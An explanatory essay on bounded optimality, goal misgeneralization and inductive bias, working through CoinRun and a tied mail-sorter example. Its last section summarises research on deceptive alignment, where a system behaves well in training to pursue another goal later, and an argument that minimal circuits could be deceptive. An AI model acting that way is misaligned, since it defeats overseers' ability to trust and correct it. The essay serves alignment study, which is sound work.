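# Inductive bias, performance criteria and the behaviour of trained systems outside their training distribution

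## Bounded optimality, training and distribution shift

Developers train a machine-learning system on a limited range of situations and then use it in a wider one. A good training score shows how the system acts in situations like those it was trained on, but it may not show how the system will act elsewhere, even if the reward used in training was exactly right.

In the game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that has earned reward, to train an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, against a wall. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward was correct. But on these levels, "go to the coin"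 and "go right" earn the same 10 points. They lead to different behaviour only when the coin is moved, and an agent that has learned to go right will then run past it, as theirs generally did.

Going to the coin is the *intended goal*, the one the designers have in mind. Going right is a *proxy goal*, another goal that requires the same or nearly the same behaviour in training. A level with the coin somewhere in the middle is a *distinguishing environment*, because the two goals require different behaviour there.

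An agent that just goes right may do as well on the training levels as any agent could. Making this claim precise requires a definition of "as well as possible" that fits real, limited machines.

### The best program for a given machine

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) proposed bounded optimality as a foundation for artificial intelligence. Roughly, an agent is bounded-optimal if its program is the best one its hardware can run, given the environments it will face. The exact definition requires a machine, a program, an environment class and a utility function.

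The machine M, which the paper calls the "architecture", is the fixed, limited hardware. At each time step it executes a finite number of the program's instructions and outputs an action. If the program is still computing, that action may be null, and the agent does nothing while the world keeps changing. The program l turns the agent's perceptions and the program's own internal state into behaviour. L_M is the finite set of all programs that M can run.

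An environment E consists of a set of states, a starting state, a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the agent's action, and a filter that determines how much of the state the agent perceives. An *environment class* **E** is a set of environments, each with a probability p(E). In CoinRun, each generated level is an environment, and the level generator determines the probabilities.

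The utility function U assigns a number to a whole history of states. Russell and Subramanian treat U as external to the agent. It defines the designer's problem, and a program can score well on it without representing it.

Running l on M in the environment E produces one history, and V(l, M, E) is the utility of that history. For a whole class, the value is the probability-weighted sum of the values in the single environments:

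V(l, M, **E**) = Σ p(E) · V(l, M, E), summed over every E in **E**.

Definition 6 of the paper then picks out the bounded-optimal program:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), with l ranging over L_M.

"Argmax" means the program with the highest value, or any one of the programs tied for it. A program has *bounded optimality* if no other program that can run on the same machine has higher expected performance over the environment class.

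A small example from Russell and Subramanian shows that the best program depends on the machine it runs on. An agent must act before a deadline that is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and each possible deadline counts as one environment. The agent has a decision rule that takes 7 seconds and yields an expected reward of 0.7, and a cruder one that takes 5 seconds and yields 0.5. The slow rule finishes in time in 30% of cases, so a program that runs it alone has an expected reward of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The crude rule finishes in time in 50% of cases, so its program does better, at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, even though its decisions are worse. On a machine twice as fast, the slow rule's program does better, at 0.455 against 0.375.

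Older definitions of rationality require an agent to always take the action with the highest expected utility. No real machine can do this, because the world changes before the calculation ends. Russell and Subramanian applied the standard to programs instead of single actions, because designers control programs and a machine that can run only finitely many of them must have a best one.

Their example of a machine with finitely many possible programs is a chess computer with 8 megabytes of program memory. The memory holds 2^26 bits, so there are 2^(2^26) different programs, most of which can't play legal chess. At least one of them has the best expected result against a given population of grandmasters under tournament rules. Russell (2017) says in *Defining Intelligence* that "one or some small equivalent class of programs" does better than all the others.

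### Training as a search for that program

Nobody could try all those programs one by one, so training is a rough search among them. *Supplement to Why AI alignment could be hard*, on the blog Cold Takes, describes a version for tic-tac-toe. The search starts with a random strategy, plays it against a copy of itself, changes a handful of moves at random until some variant beats the original, and repeats until the result seems strong. Deep learning follows the same pattern, but the candidates are settings of a neural network's numerical parameters, and gradient descent replaces the random changes with many small adjustments, each in a direction that should improve the score on the training data.

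In Russell and Subramanian's terms, the network's design and the hardware it runs on make up the machine, each setting of the parameters is a program, and the training score serves as the utility function. The correspondence is loose but useful. The search over programs uses only a finite sample of the environment class, the levels that the agent happened to play.

In *Computational Rationality*, Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014) apply bounded optimality to human psychology and warn against confusing the resources needed to find the best program with those needed to run it. The developers supply the resources for the search, and the machine only has to run the resulting program. A trained agent can therefore fall short of l_opt, even though its machine could have run a better program, because the training sample was small or the search stopped early.

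Russell and Subramanian worked out a case in which this shortfall has a known limit. Their learner observes training episodes, together with the utility that each one earned, and selects decision rules from a finite language, one rule for each running time. It also estimates how good each rule is, and a separate procedure then arranges the rules into a program l. Suppose that each learned rule comes within ε of the best rule in its class, except with probability δ, and that each estimate of quality is off by at most ε_q, except with probability δ_q. Then

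V(l_opt, M, **E**) − V(l, M, **E**) ≤ ε + 2ε_q

with probability greater than 1 − m(δ + δ_q), where m is the number of rules in l_opt. The factor of 2 is there because the estimates can err upwards for the program that the procedure chose and downwards for a better one. For suitable rule languages, the number of episodes needed grows only polynomially as one asks for smaller errors.

They offer the theorem mainly to illustrate how learning can converge on a bounded-optimal program. It assumes that episodes keep coming from the same distribution, which they call too restrictive because an agent that learns may change the episodes it meets next. Even when this condition holds, the theorem limits only the average over **E**, so a program that goes right and a program that goes to the coin can both have a shortfall of zero.

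### Outside the training distribution

A system is *off-distribution* when it is in an environment that has zero or negligible probability under the training distribution. Such an environment has a weight at or near zero in the sum that defines V, so a program's behaviour there hardly changes its score.

A distribution shift can also be less extreme. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that answers questions about weather reports. The temperatures in its training reports average 10 °C, with a standard deviation of 5 °C. Then reports start to arrive from a hotter country, where the average is 20 °C and the standard deviation is 4 °C. A reading of 20 °C is only two standard deviations above the old average. About one training report in 44 would have been at least that warm, whereas CoinRun training never included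 a coin in the middle of the level.

Lewis and colleagues allow for such gaps in their version of the theory. They use separate symbols for the environments that shaped a program and the environment in which somebody observes it. A program can be optimal for the former and still look foolish in the latter. They give the example of human forgetting, which may be the best policy given how quickly the chance of needing a piece of information declines in ordinary life, but can look like a defect in an experiment with different statistics.

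The definition should cover negligible probabilities as well as zero because training accepts programs that are only close to the best. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a precise version of this for a setting in which each level is scored from 0 to 1. Let α be the share of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy goal, and let ε be how far below the best average score the search may fall. If α is no larger than ε, at least one program within that margin pursues the proxy goal in deployment at the expense of the intended one. For example, if one training level in a hundred distinguishes the goals, a program that does as well as possible on the other 99 and fails completely on that one loses at most 0.01 on average, so a search that accepts any program within 0.01 of the best may stop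 there.

When several programs score acceptably, something other than the score must determine which one training produces. An *inductive bias* is anything other than fit to the training data that makes a learner prefer one program to another. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two parameter settings that both perform well on the training data but differ on the test data. It says that which one the developers get depends on the model's inductive biases and on random effects such as the starting values of its parameters.

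### Goal misgeneralization and loss of competence

Systems often stop behaving competently off-distribution, which is a different failure from the one in CoinRun. Shah and colleagues show both failures in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still avoided obstacles as capably as before, but it followed its partner and collected so many penalties that it scored worse than if it had stood still.

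*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a system trained with a correct reward competently pursues a proxy goal outside its training distribution. The bad partner caused goal misgeneralization, while upside-down vision caused a loss of competence.

Langosco and colleagues formalize the distinction by comparing two explanations of a system's behaviour in the new environment. In the first, the system is an agent that maximizes some reward function, with a probability assigned to each candidate function. In the second, it is a "device" that follows some fixed policy without pursuing a goal. The system has misgeneralized its goal if it earns low reward and its behaviour is, on average, more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation.

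Shah and colleagues also require that the system still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. They provisionally define a system as capable of a task if it could perform the task well after a little tuning, compared with learning it from scratch. Goal misgeneralization then occurs when a system is capable of achieving the intended goal but its untuned behaviour fits a different goal. Their account of goal misgeneralization also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning.

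Shah and colleagues' extra requirement can change whether a case counts as goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues mention that an agent might not recognize the coin anywhere but in its usual place. If that agent still runs capably to the end of the level, it meets their definition. It meets Shah and colleagues' definition only if brief tuning would teach it to fetch the coin; otherwise they would class the case as a failure of capability. Both definitions are based on behaviour, and Shah and colleagues state explicitly that the system need not have an internal representation of a goal.

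### What bias predicts and what a standard should score

Proxies are common in complex environments, and so, Langosco and colleagues argue, goal misgeneralization depends mostly on whether the inductive biases of the model and the training algorithm favour a proxy. Put generally, the thesis is this: where many programs do equally well in training and act differently off-distribution, the learner's inductive bias, and not the performance measure, settles what the trained system does. (Shah and colleagues' "random effects" already call for a small qualification, since luck may settle some cases.)

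This thesis does not establish that bounded optimality is wrong to give both coin programs the same mark. The thesis is an empirical claim about what predicts a trained system's behaviour, and such claims alone do not settle what a standard of optimality ought to score. Someone could fully accept the thesis and keep the standard, arguing that the designers should add the misplaced coins they left out of the environment class. Someone else could find that learners reliably pick up the intended goal and still want a standard that marks a program down for what it would do if the coin moved.

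Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that goal misgeneralization is possible when training maximizes an average score. They present this as a result about possibility, "rather than modeling inductive bias", and propose a different score as the remedy. Similarly, Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy that relies on feedback and depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback in training is correct. Such theorems establish which programs a criterion permits, but not which of them a learner will reach or how often.

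## Programs that score the same in training

*Tied programs* have the same expected performance over the environment class. Often several programs tie for the highest expected performance. The argmax in the definition of bounded optimality then contains all of them, so each is bounded-optimal.

Russell and Subramanian allowed for this, and called each of the best programs for their chess computer "a suitable candidate" for l_opt. Russell was less precise in 2017, when he mentioned a "small equivalent class" of best programs but then said "that's the program that we should aim for". The singular is fine if the programs in the class are equivalent in every way that matters to the designer, but the definition only makes them equivalent in V.

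Later restatements handle ties differently. Lewis and colleagues write the solution explicitly as a set of optimal programs, each with its own policy. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021) calls a program bounded-optimal if its expected utility is "higher than for any other program". Taken literally, this definition means that a machine has no bounded-optimal program when two programs tie for best. Russell and Subramanian's version avoids this problem but leaves open which of the best programs the designer gets.

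### Why ties exist

Let l and l′ be two programs that run on the machine M. Suppose that in every environment with positive probability, they choose the same action after every sequence of perceptions that arises when l runs there. Then l and l′ have the same value, even if they choose different actions after every other sequence.

To see why, run both programs in one such environment E. Both runs begin in the same starting state, so the first perception is the same. If the runs have matched up to some moment, the two programs have received the same perceptions and therefore take the same action. The next state depends only on the current state and the action, so it matches too. Step by step, the two runs produce the same history of states. Utility depends only on that history, so V(l, M, E) = V(l′, M, E). Multiplying by p(E) and adding up over the class gives

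V(l, M, **E**) = V(l′, M, **E**),

because environments with p(E) = 0 contribute nothing to either sum. Russell and Subramanian's environments are deterministic, but the argument carries over to environments with chance events if one applies it to each way the chance events can turn out.

We can therefore create a tie by changing what a bounded-optimal program does after perceptions that never arise in the class. If the changed program still fits on the machine, it is also bounded-optimal.

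Many ties are harmless. If the best chess program leaves 1,000 bits of memory unread, every setting of those bits counts as a different program, so at least 2^1000 programs tie and all of them play the same chess. Russell's class is therefore "small" only if these copies count as one program. Ties matter when the programs would act differently in some environment outside the training class, as the two CoinRun programs would if the coin moved.

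Whether programs tie depends on the machine as well as on the environments. A program that looks for the coin has more to compute than one that just runs right. On a slow enough machine, the extra computation might make the player react too late to an enemy. The program that runs right would then have the higher value on the training levels, and bounded optimality would select the proxy goal. On a faster machine, the delay might disappear and the two programs would tie.

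### A mail sorter with four best programs

Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that reads the addresses on letters and drops each one into a bin. It must deal with each letter before the next arrives, which happens at an unpredictable time. Its program is a sequence of rules. Each rule is a black box with a running time and a quality, which is the expected reward for the action it recommends. If the reward is 1 for a correctly sorted letter and 0 for a misrouted one, a rule's quality is its probability of choosing the right bin.

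The machine runs the rules in order. When a signal announces the deadline, the machine acts on the best rule that has finished. If all the rules finish early, it acts at once. In the simplest version, a letter earns nothing if no rule has finished in time.

To show how to calculate a program's value, they use three rules:

- r1 takes 2 seconds and has a quality of 0.2.
- r2 takes 5 seconds and has a quality of 0.5.
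- r3 takes 7 seconds and has a quality of 0.7.

The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment from 0 to 10 seconds. r2 and r3 are the crude and slow rules that were worth 0.25 and 0.21 when each ran alone. A program may now run several rules in turn, and its value is

V = Σ [P(T_{i+1}) − P(T_i)] · Q_i.

T_i is the time at which the i-th rule finishes, P(t) is the probability that the deadline has fallen by time t, and Q_i is the highest quality among the first i rules. The bracketed term is the probability that the deadline falls between the end of rule i and the end of rule i+1. For the last rule in the sequence, P(T_{i+1}) is set to 1.

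In the sequence r1r2r3, the rules would finish at 2, 7 and 14 seconds, so the value is

(0.7 − 0.2) × 0.2 + (1 − 0.7) × 0.5 + (1 − 1) × 0.7 = 0.25.

Russell and Subramanian give only this figure, and they later name r1r2 as a bounded-optimal sequence for the same deadlines. The other scores follow from their formula. The sequences r2, r1r2 and r2r3 also score 0.25, while r3 and r1r3 score 0.21 and r1 scores 0.16. These are all the sequences that run from lower to higher quality, and they prove that at least one optimal program has that form. So this small machine has at least four bounded-optimal programs.

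The four programs no longer score the same when the deadlines change. The table, again calculated from the paper's rules, shows what each would earn per letter if every deadline fell at 3, 6 or 15 seconds.

| Program | Rules finish at | Deadline uniform, 0–10 s | Always 3 s | Always 6 s | Always 15 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r2 | 5 s | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| r1r2 | 2 s, 7 s | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
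| r2r3 | 5 s, 12 s | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| r1r2r3 | 2 s, 7 s, 14 s | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Best possible with these rules | | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

r2 and r2r3 tie because they make the same choice for every letter in the class. If the deadline falls before 5 seconds, neither has a recommendation. If it falls later, both use r2's, since r3 would need until 12 seconds and no deadline in the class is that late. r1r2 and r1r2r3 match in the same way.

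The proof above doesn't cover these pairs, because their timing differs. Run alone, r2 acts as soon as it finishes, whereas r2r3 keeps computing until the deadline signal. They still score the same, because Russell and Subramanian define a deadline so that an action has the same utility at any time before it.

r2 and r1r2 tie by cancellation. If the deadline falls between 2 and 5 seconds, which has a probability of 0.3, r1r2 can fall back on r1 and earn 0.2, while r2 earns nothing. That gives r1r2 an advantage of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. If the deadline falls between 5 and 7 seconds, which has a probability of 0.2, r2 earns 0.5 and r1r2 still has only r1's recommendation. That gives r2 an advantage of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. At all other times the two earn the same, so their averages are equal.

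The tie between r1r2 and r2 depends on the exact numbers. If r1's quality were 0.21 instead of 0.2, r1r2 would score 0.255 and r2 would still score 0.25. A new mix of familiar deadlines can also break the tie. Deadlines close to 3 seconds were common in training, but if all deadlines are now close to 3 seconds, r1r2 scores 0.2 per letter and r2 scores 0.

The tie between r2 and r2r3 is much more robust. The two programs would still tie under any weighting of the deadlines between 0 and 10 seconds and any change in the qualities of the rules. Only a deadline of 12 seconds or more can separate them, and training never included one. A developer who examined the training results deadline by deadline could therefore discover the difference between r2 and r1r2, but would see none between r2 and r2r3.

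### How the sorter's tie gets broken

A learner that breaks the tie by choosing the shortest program will return r2, which also needs the least computing time. But when deadlines are fixed at 3 or 15 seconds, r2 never does better than any of the other three programs, and in each case it does worse than two of them. The longest of the four, r1r2r3, is optimal in both cases.

Longer programs are not always better. At 6 seconds r2 scores 0.5 and r1r2r3 only 0.2, and no program in the table is always best, although Russell and Subramanian also construct "universal" programs that can handle any deadline on a faster machine. But they prove that adding a better rule to the end of a sequence never lowers its value, so r2r3 does at least as well as r2 whatever the deadlines are.

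That result depends on the utility function not penalising computing time before the deadline. If it subtracted 0.001 for each second of computation, r2 would beat r2r3 on the training deadlines, because r3 would use time without ever finishing. r2 would still do worse than r2r3 at 15 seconds. A small change to the performance measure can therefore break a tie in favour of the program that does worse after the shift.

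Russell and Subramanian's algorithms break this tie in different ways. Their general algorithm, which handles any distribution of deadlines, looks for the best sequence that ends in the highest-quality rule, because at least one optimal sequence always does. With these three rules it returns r2r3 or r1r2r3. Another algorithm, for uniformly distributed deadlines that leave too little time to run every rule, drops any rule that can't finish before the last possible deadline, since dropping it doesn't lower the program's value. It returns r2 or r1r2. Both algorithms are correct, and both return a program with a value of 0.25. But when letters arrive 15 seconds apart, the sorter built by the general algorithm puts 70% of them in the right bin, and the sorter built by the other puts 50% in the right bin.

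The difference comes from an inductive bias, in this case a convention that simplified a search. Cognitive scientists face a similar situation when they explain a chess player's moves. Lewis and colleagues describe the usual approach, which explains correct moves by the player's goal of winning. That goal can't explain why a player systematically favours some of several equally good moves, so psychologists look to the mechanism that chooses the moves.

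Russell and Subramanian do report a kind of robustness for longer programs. They simulated a letter sorter that could choose from 40 neural networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. When about six letters arrived a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network, and its performance hardly changed as the arrival times became more variable. They suggest that a bounded agent should have a range of default behaviours, from crude to sophisticated. However, they fitted the sequence to each distribution of arrival times. The simulation therefore shows that fallbacks help when the designer knows how variable the deadlines will be, but not that one fixed program would still perform well if the deadlines changed unexpectedly.

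### Differences too small for training to detect

Programs can also be effectively tied when one of them is strictly better. Suppose one letter in 1,000 has a deadline of 15 seconds and the rest are as before. r2r3 is then better than r2 by only 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002, but r2 is no longer bounded-optimal by the strict definition.

This difference may not show up in training. A sample of 1,000 letters has a 37% chance of containing no 15-second deadline, in which case r2 and r2r3 get exactly the same score. Even when the sample includes some long deadlines, the difference in score is tiny compared with the chance variation in which letters the rules read correctly.

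The Hoeffding bound limits the chance that the average of n independent scores between 0 and 1 is off by more than e to at most 2·exp(−2ne²). Using this bound, developers need about 184 million letters to guarantee with 95% confidence that a program's measured score is within 0.0001 of its true value. They could manage with far fewer by running both programs on the same letters, because r2 and r2r3 differ only on the long deadlines, but they would still have to wait for enough long deadlines to arrive.

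The result by Abdel Sadek and colleagues on rare distinguishing levels concerns near-ties like this one, where the difference is smaller than the search's tolerance. In practice, an exact tie often can't be distinguished from a near one. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, use the term "underspecification" for cases where multiple models are indistinguishable in accuracy on familiar data but differ in other ways, such as their performance on unfamiliar data.

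### What a learning guarantee measures

A proof that learning converges on the optimum may not remove the problem. Russell and Subramanian's learning theorem (Theorem 7 in their paper) is such a proof, and it bounds the shortfall of the learned program l by ε + 2ε_q. The steps of the proof show what the guarantee covers.

Let s be the sequence that has the same running times as l_opt but uses the learned rules. Each learned rule is at most ε worse than the one it replaces. The value of a sequence is a weighted sum of its rules' qualities, with weights that sum to at most 1, so s is at most ε worse than l_opt. The procedure that builds the program doesn't have access to the true values, so it picks the sequence l with the highest estimated value. Each estimate is off by at most ε_q, so l is at most 2ε_q worse than s, and therefore at most ε + 2ε_q worse than l_opt. With ε = 0.01 and ε_q =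 0.005, the learned program is within 0.02 of the best. If l_opt contains two rules and each source of error has a 1% chance of exceeding its limit, this holds with a probability above 0.96.

Every quantity in the proof is an average over the environment class. A rule's quality is its expected reward on letters from the training distribution, and the weights are the probabilities of the training deadlines. Russell and Subramanian take the distribution of deadlines and the running times as given, and their algorithm learns only the rules and their qualities. If the distribution of letters or deadlines changes, the inequality still holds for the old averages, but they no longer describe the sorter's work.

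Better learning from more training letters wouldn't necessarily close the gap between these programs. If the learner finds the best rules and estimates their qualities without error, so that ε and ε_q are both zero, the theorem guarantees a program worth exactly 0.25. The programs r2, r1r2, r2r3 and r1r2r3 all satisfy this guarantee, but with deadlines at 15 seconds, two of them earn 0.5 and the other two earn 0.7.

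Errors in the estimates can determine whether the procedure selects r1r2 or r2. It selects r1r2 if half the estimated quality of r1 is more than a fifth of the estimated quality of r2. If r2 is correctly estimated at 0.5, the threshold for r1 is 0.2, which is also its true quality. A sample that gives an estimate of 0.21 for r1 therefore results in r1r2, which can handle steady 3-second deadlines, while one that gives 0.19 results in r2, which sorts nothing under those deadlines. The theorem holds in either case, because both programs are worth 0.25 on the training distribution. The estimate of r3's quality cannot affect the choice between r2 and r2r3, because r3 has a weight of zero in the training value of both.

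Ties can also arise between single rules. Russell and Subramanian's procedure describes each rule by two numbers, its running time and its quality, and keeps one rule for each running time. Suppose every letter in the training mail carried a coloured sticker for its district. One rule reads the handwritten postcode and another reads the sticker, and they take equally long and are equally accurate. The procedure could keep either one, and the theorem gives the same guarantee for both. If the post office stops using stickers, a sorter with the sticker rule will have no stickers to read.

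The theorem makes no assumption about what the correct rule looks like. It can therefore apply to many kinds of task, but it gives no reason to expect the learner to choose the postcode over the sticker. The learner's choice depends on the order in which it searches its rule language, or on whatever else it uses to choose between rules with equal scores.

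## How a prior chooses among equally good programs

Whether the mail sorter ends up reading postcodes or stickers depends on the learner's inductive bias. The usual definition of "bias" comes from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 described it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the training examples (quoted in Gordon and desJardins, 1995).

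Lecture notes by Riddle (1998) contain a more exact version. A learner's inductive bias is any minimal set of assertions that, together with the training data and the description of a new example, logically implies the learner's classification of that example. Riddle's example is candidate elimination, a method that keeps every hypothesis in its language that fits the data. Its bias is the assertion that the correct concept is in that language.

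An inductive bias can be a *restriction* on which programs the learner can express, or a *preference* among the programs it can express. A mail sorter with a black-and-white camera can't use a rule about coloured stickers. One with a colour camera could use that rule or another, and might settle on the sticker rule because it tries shorter rules first. If we write the bias as a prior, a restriction gives some programs a probability of zero, while a preference gives programs unequal probabilities above zero. Evidence can overturn a preference but not a restriction, because it can't raise a probability of zero.

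### Why a learner needs a bias

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses bowls of oatmeal to show what happens without a prior. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose a learner has tried six kinds and none was tasty. There are four ways to label the other two kinds, and each kind is tasty in half of them. If the learner can express all four labellings and favours none of them, it has no basis for a prediction. This is why Mitchell thought that generalization requires bias.

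*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) proved a general version, one of the "no-free-lunch" theorems. It concerns *off-training-set error*, a learner's error on inputs not in its training data. Averaged over all possible labellings with equal weight, this error is 1/2 for every learner. In the oatmeal example, any guess about the two untried kinds is entirely right under one labelling, half right under two and entirely wrong under one. On this average, cross-validation, which picks the method that does best on held-out data, does no better than "anti-cross-validation", which picks the worst. The result depends on how errors are counted, and Wolpert notes that some learners do have an advantage if the penalty is the square of the error.

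The theorem also depends on which inputs appear in the test. Baxter (1999), in *Some observations concerning Off Training Set (OTS) error*, showed that if the test distribution is fixed in advance, the theorem applies only when it has no overlap with the training distribution. He thought this made the result uninteresting, since nobody would train a network to recognize faces by showing it handwritten characters. But CoinRun agents meet exactly this condition when the coin moves, because no training level had a coin in the middle. (The moved-coin levels do have far more in common with the training levels than faces have with handwriting.)

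The equal weighting is harder to defend. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because the next kind of bowl is still a fifty-fifty guess however many kinds the learner has tried. Wolpert argued that critics have no better grounds for any other weighting, since as many weightings favour one algorithm as favour its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this argument treats all weightings equally, just as the original treated all labellings equally. They accept the weaker result that for every rule that goes from data alone to predictions, there is some situation in which it does badly and another rule does well. This shows that every such rule has a bias, but not that all biases are equally good.

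Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue from real data instead. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that outputs it. At most a fraction 2^(1−k) of all strings of a given length can be compressed by k bits or more, so no more than one string in 524,288 can be compressed by even 20 bits. Real datasets compress by far more than 20 bits, so they are nothing like random draws from all possible datasets. Goldblum and colleagues recommend a learner that can express a wide range of functions but favours simple ones.

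Their reply explains why learning works at all, but it doesn't settle the CoinRun case. Goldblum and colleagues themselves distinguish unlearnable problems from test samples outside the training distribution. If the world is simple, we can discount programs that do something arbitrary in every new level, but we can't rule out either "go to the coin" or "go right" on those grounds, because both are simple.

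### Equal likelihoods leave the prior odds unchanged

Let h₁ and h₂ be two hypotheses and D the training data. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each hypothesis after seeing the data:

P(h₁ | D) = P(D | h₁) · P(h₁) / P(D),

and similarly for h₂. When we divide one equation by the other, P(D) cancels:

P(h₁ | D) / P(h₂ | D) = [P(D | h₁) / P(D | h₂)] × [P(h₁) / P(h₂)].

The first bracket is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better h₁ predicts the data than h₂ does. If both give the data the same probability, the ratio equals 1, and the odds after training are the same as the prior odds. More data of the same kind multiply the odds by 1 again, so a million further levels with the coin at the right-hand end would not change the odds between "go right" and "go to the coin".

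Suppose a simplicity prior halves a program's probability for every extra bit in its description. If "go right" is 10 bits shorter than "go to the coin", the prior odds are 2^10, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of "go right". If the learner then sees a level with a misplaced coin, together with evidence that favours "go to the coin" by 99 to 1, the odds for "go right" fall to about 10 to 1. After a second such observation, the combined evidence is 99 × 99 = 9,801 to 1, and "go to the coin" is ahead by about 9.6 to 1.

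Each of these observations provides log₂ 99, or about 6.6, bits of evidence, so it would take 16 of them to overturn a gap of 100 bits. If only one training level in a thousand distinguishes the two goals, the learner needs about 16,000 levels on average to see 16 that do.

A prior can matter a great deal to this choice and hardly at all to a guarantee about test error. Goldblum and colleagues use a bound which says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a program's true error exceeds its training error by no more than

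√[(K · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where K is the program's description length in bits and n is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.1866 for a program of 1,000 bits and 0.1875 for one of 1,010 bits. The bound treats the two programs almost identically, although the prior behind it favours the shorter one by 1,024 to 1. And like Russell and Subramanian's theorem, it covers only errors on the training distribution.

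Two programs can tie in expected performance without having equal likelihood. The mail-sorting programs r2 and r1r2 tie only on average, so a record of how a reference sorter handled each letter could still favour one of them.

A neural network does not literally apply Bayes' rule during training. One form of reinforcement learning comes closer, because it penalizes a system for moving away from its starting behaviour. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, describe this as Bayesian inference with the reward as evidence. At the optimum, two behaviours with equal reward keep the relative odds they had at the start.

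### The choice of description language

Calculating the 10-bit gap required choosing a language in which to measure programs. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1940s how much such a choice can matter. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone observed it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody observed it before then. Before that date, every emerald anyone has examined is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit these observations equally well, but they imply different colours for any emerald first observed later.

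*Goodman's new riddle of induction* explains why "grue" can't be dismissed just because its definition needs two colours and a date. Let "bleen" apply to blue objects observed before the date and to green objects not so observed. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, "green" has the complicated definition: grue if observed before the date, and otherwise bleen. Ruling out terms that refer to particular times doesn't help much either, because it would exclude legitimate terms in cosmology such as "occurring within 30 milliseconds of the big bang", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility*.

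The same reversal works for programs. Suppose that in language A, the shortest description of "go right" is 100 bits long and that of "go to the coin" is 110 bits. In language B, a 0 followed by any description in language A means the same as that description, and a 1 followed by 90 zeros means "go to the coin". "Go right" then takes 101 bits in language B, and "go to the coin" takes 91. The gap is still 10 bits, but the odds of 1,024 to 1 now favour "go to the coin". We can't tell from the training data which language is better, because both programs fit the data equally well.

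If each language can run an interpreter for the other, switching languages changes no program's length by more than the length of the longer interpreter. With interpreters of 1,000 bits, the choice of language is unimportant when two programs differ in length by millions of bits. But if one program is 10 bits shorter in the first language, then in the second it could be anything from 2,010 bits shorter to 1,990 bits longer than the other program.

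Belrose and Pope make a related objection to arguments from simplicity. A short description makes a hypothesis probable only if the description language assigns short descriptions to probable hypotheses, in which case "simple" just means "likely". A neural network's architecture and training procedure determine its description language, and only experiments can show which programs are short in that language.

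### Whether simplicity or speed favours the intended goal

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) argues that both simplicity and speed can favour proxy goals. Its example is human evolution. Pain is easy to specify and detect, whereas an infant that cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out how a stubbed toe affected its chances of having descendants. Going right in CoinRun seems to have the same advantages over finding the coin.

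They also described a more troubling possibility, *deceptive alignment*, in which a system behaves well in training because it expects this to help it pursue some other goal later. This would greatly enlarge the set of proxy goals, because a system that reasons this way would behave well in training with almost any goal.

*Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, a post based on research at OpenAI, argues that a simplicity bias might select such a system. For a complex enough task, the shortest program that does well may be a general optimizer, a program that searches for ways to achieve a goal. The shortest optimizer would have a very simple goal. Most simple goals differ from the intended one, and an optimizer with one of these other goals could still score well in training if it had something to gain from being selected. The post warns that this argument doesn't carry over directly to real machine-learning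 systems.

A speed bias looks more promising, because a deceptive program has to keep checking whether it is still in training, which an honest program doesn't need to do. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had therefore asked whether the fastest program for a task could ever be deceptive. The post takes "fastest" to mean the smallest circuit and argues that such a circuit could be deceptive.

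The proof starts with a set of tasks and the smallest circuit, π, whose average score on them is at least B. Suppose that π learns how to do each task as it goes along, and that on one task it learns a deceptive program. The tasks can be combined into one big task that begins by picking one of them at random. A circuit's expected score on the big task equals its average score over the set, so π is also the smallest circuit that scores at least B on the big task. The big task therefore has a deceptive smallest circuit.

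In the comments, one reader asked why the fastest program would learn at all. The reader argued that a speed bias removes wasted computation, so it should also remove the learning and hardcode what would have been learned, perhaps as a table of answers. The author replied that a table has to grow with the number of tasks, while a learning algorithm doesn't, and that a smallest circuit has to be small in width as well as depth, which rules out a huge table even if it is fast. After some argument, the reader accepted that a smallest circuit and a fastest program are different things. That weakens the objection, but it also makes the result weaker evidence about a bias towards speed alone.

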